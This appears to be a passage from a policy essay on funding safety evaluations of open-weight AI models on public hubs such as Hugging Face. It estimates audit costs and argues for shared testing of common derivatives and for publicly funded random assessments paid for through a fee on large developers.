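A hub can test models that their makers don't test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem and notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break their rules. At $1 each, auditing the roughly 2,500 repositories added to Hugging Face every day would cost about $900,000 a year, and auditing the existing 3 million would cost $3 million. The real cost would be higher because the hub would also have to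 run the models, though it could skip those that can't generate text. Uploaders might move to a less careful hub if the checks were slow or often wrong.

A business that deploys a model should pay to test its own instructions, tools and filters, since nobody else knows how it will use them. But if a hundred businesses use the same derivative, they shouldn't each pay to test its basic refusals. Publishing the results of one set of tests, or sharing the cost, would leave each business more money to test its own setup.

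Companies have little commercial reason to fund the random assessments, because these rarely find an unsafe model and everyone benefits from knowing whether a screening rule works. The assessments are therefore a good use of public money, perhaps raised through a fee on the largest developers so that taxpayers don't subsidise them. A state institute could also assess popular derivatives whose makers have disappeared, and help small developers with tests they can't afford. Mougan and colleagues would consider both a developer's size and whether it created its own constraints. By that standard, a large company that leaves only three days for testing before a launch has a weak claim to public help or an easier test.
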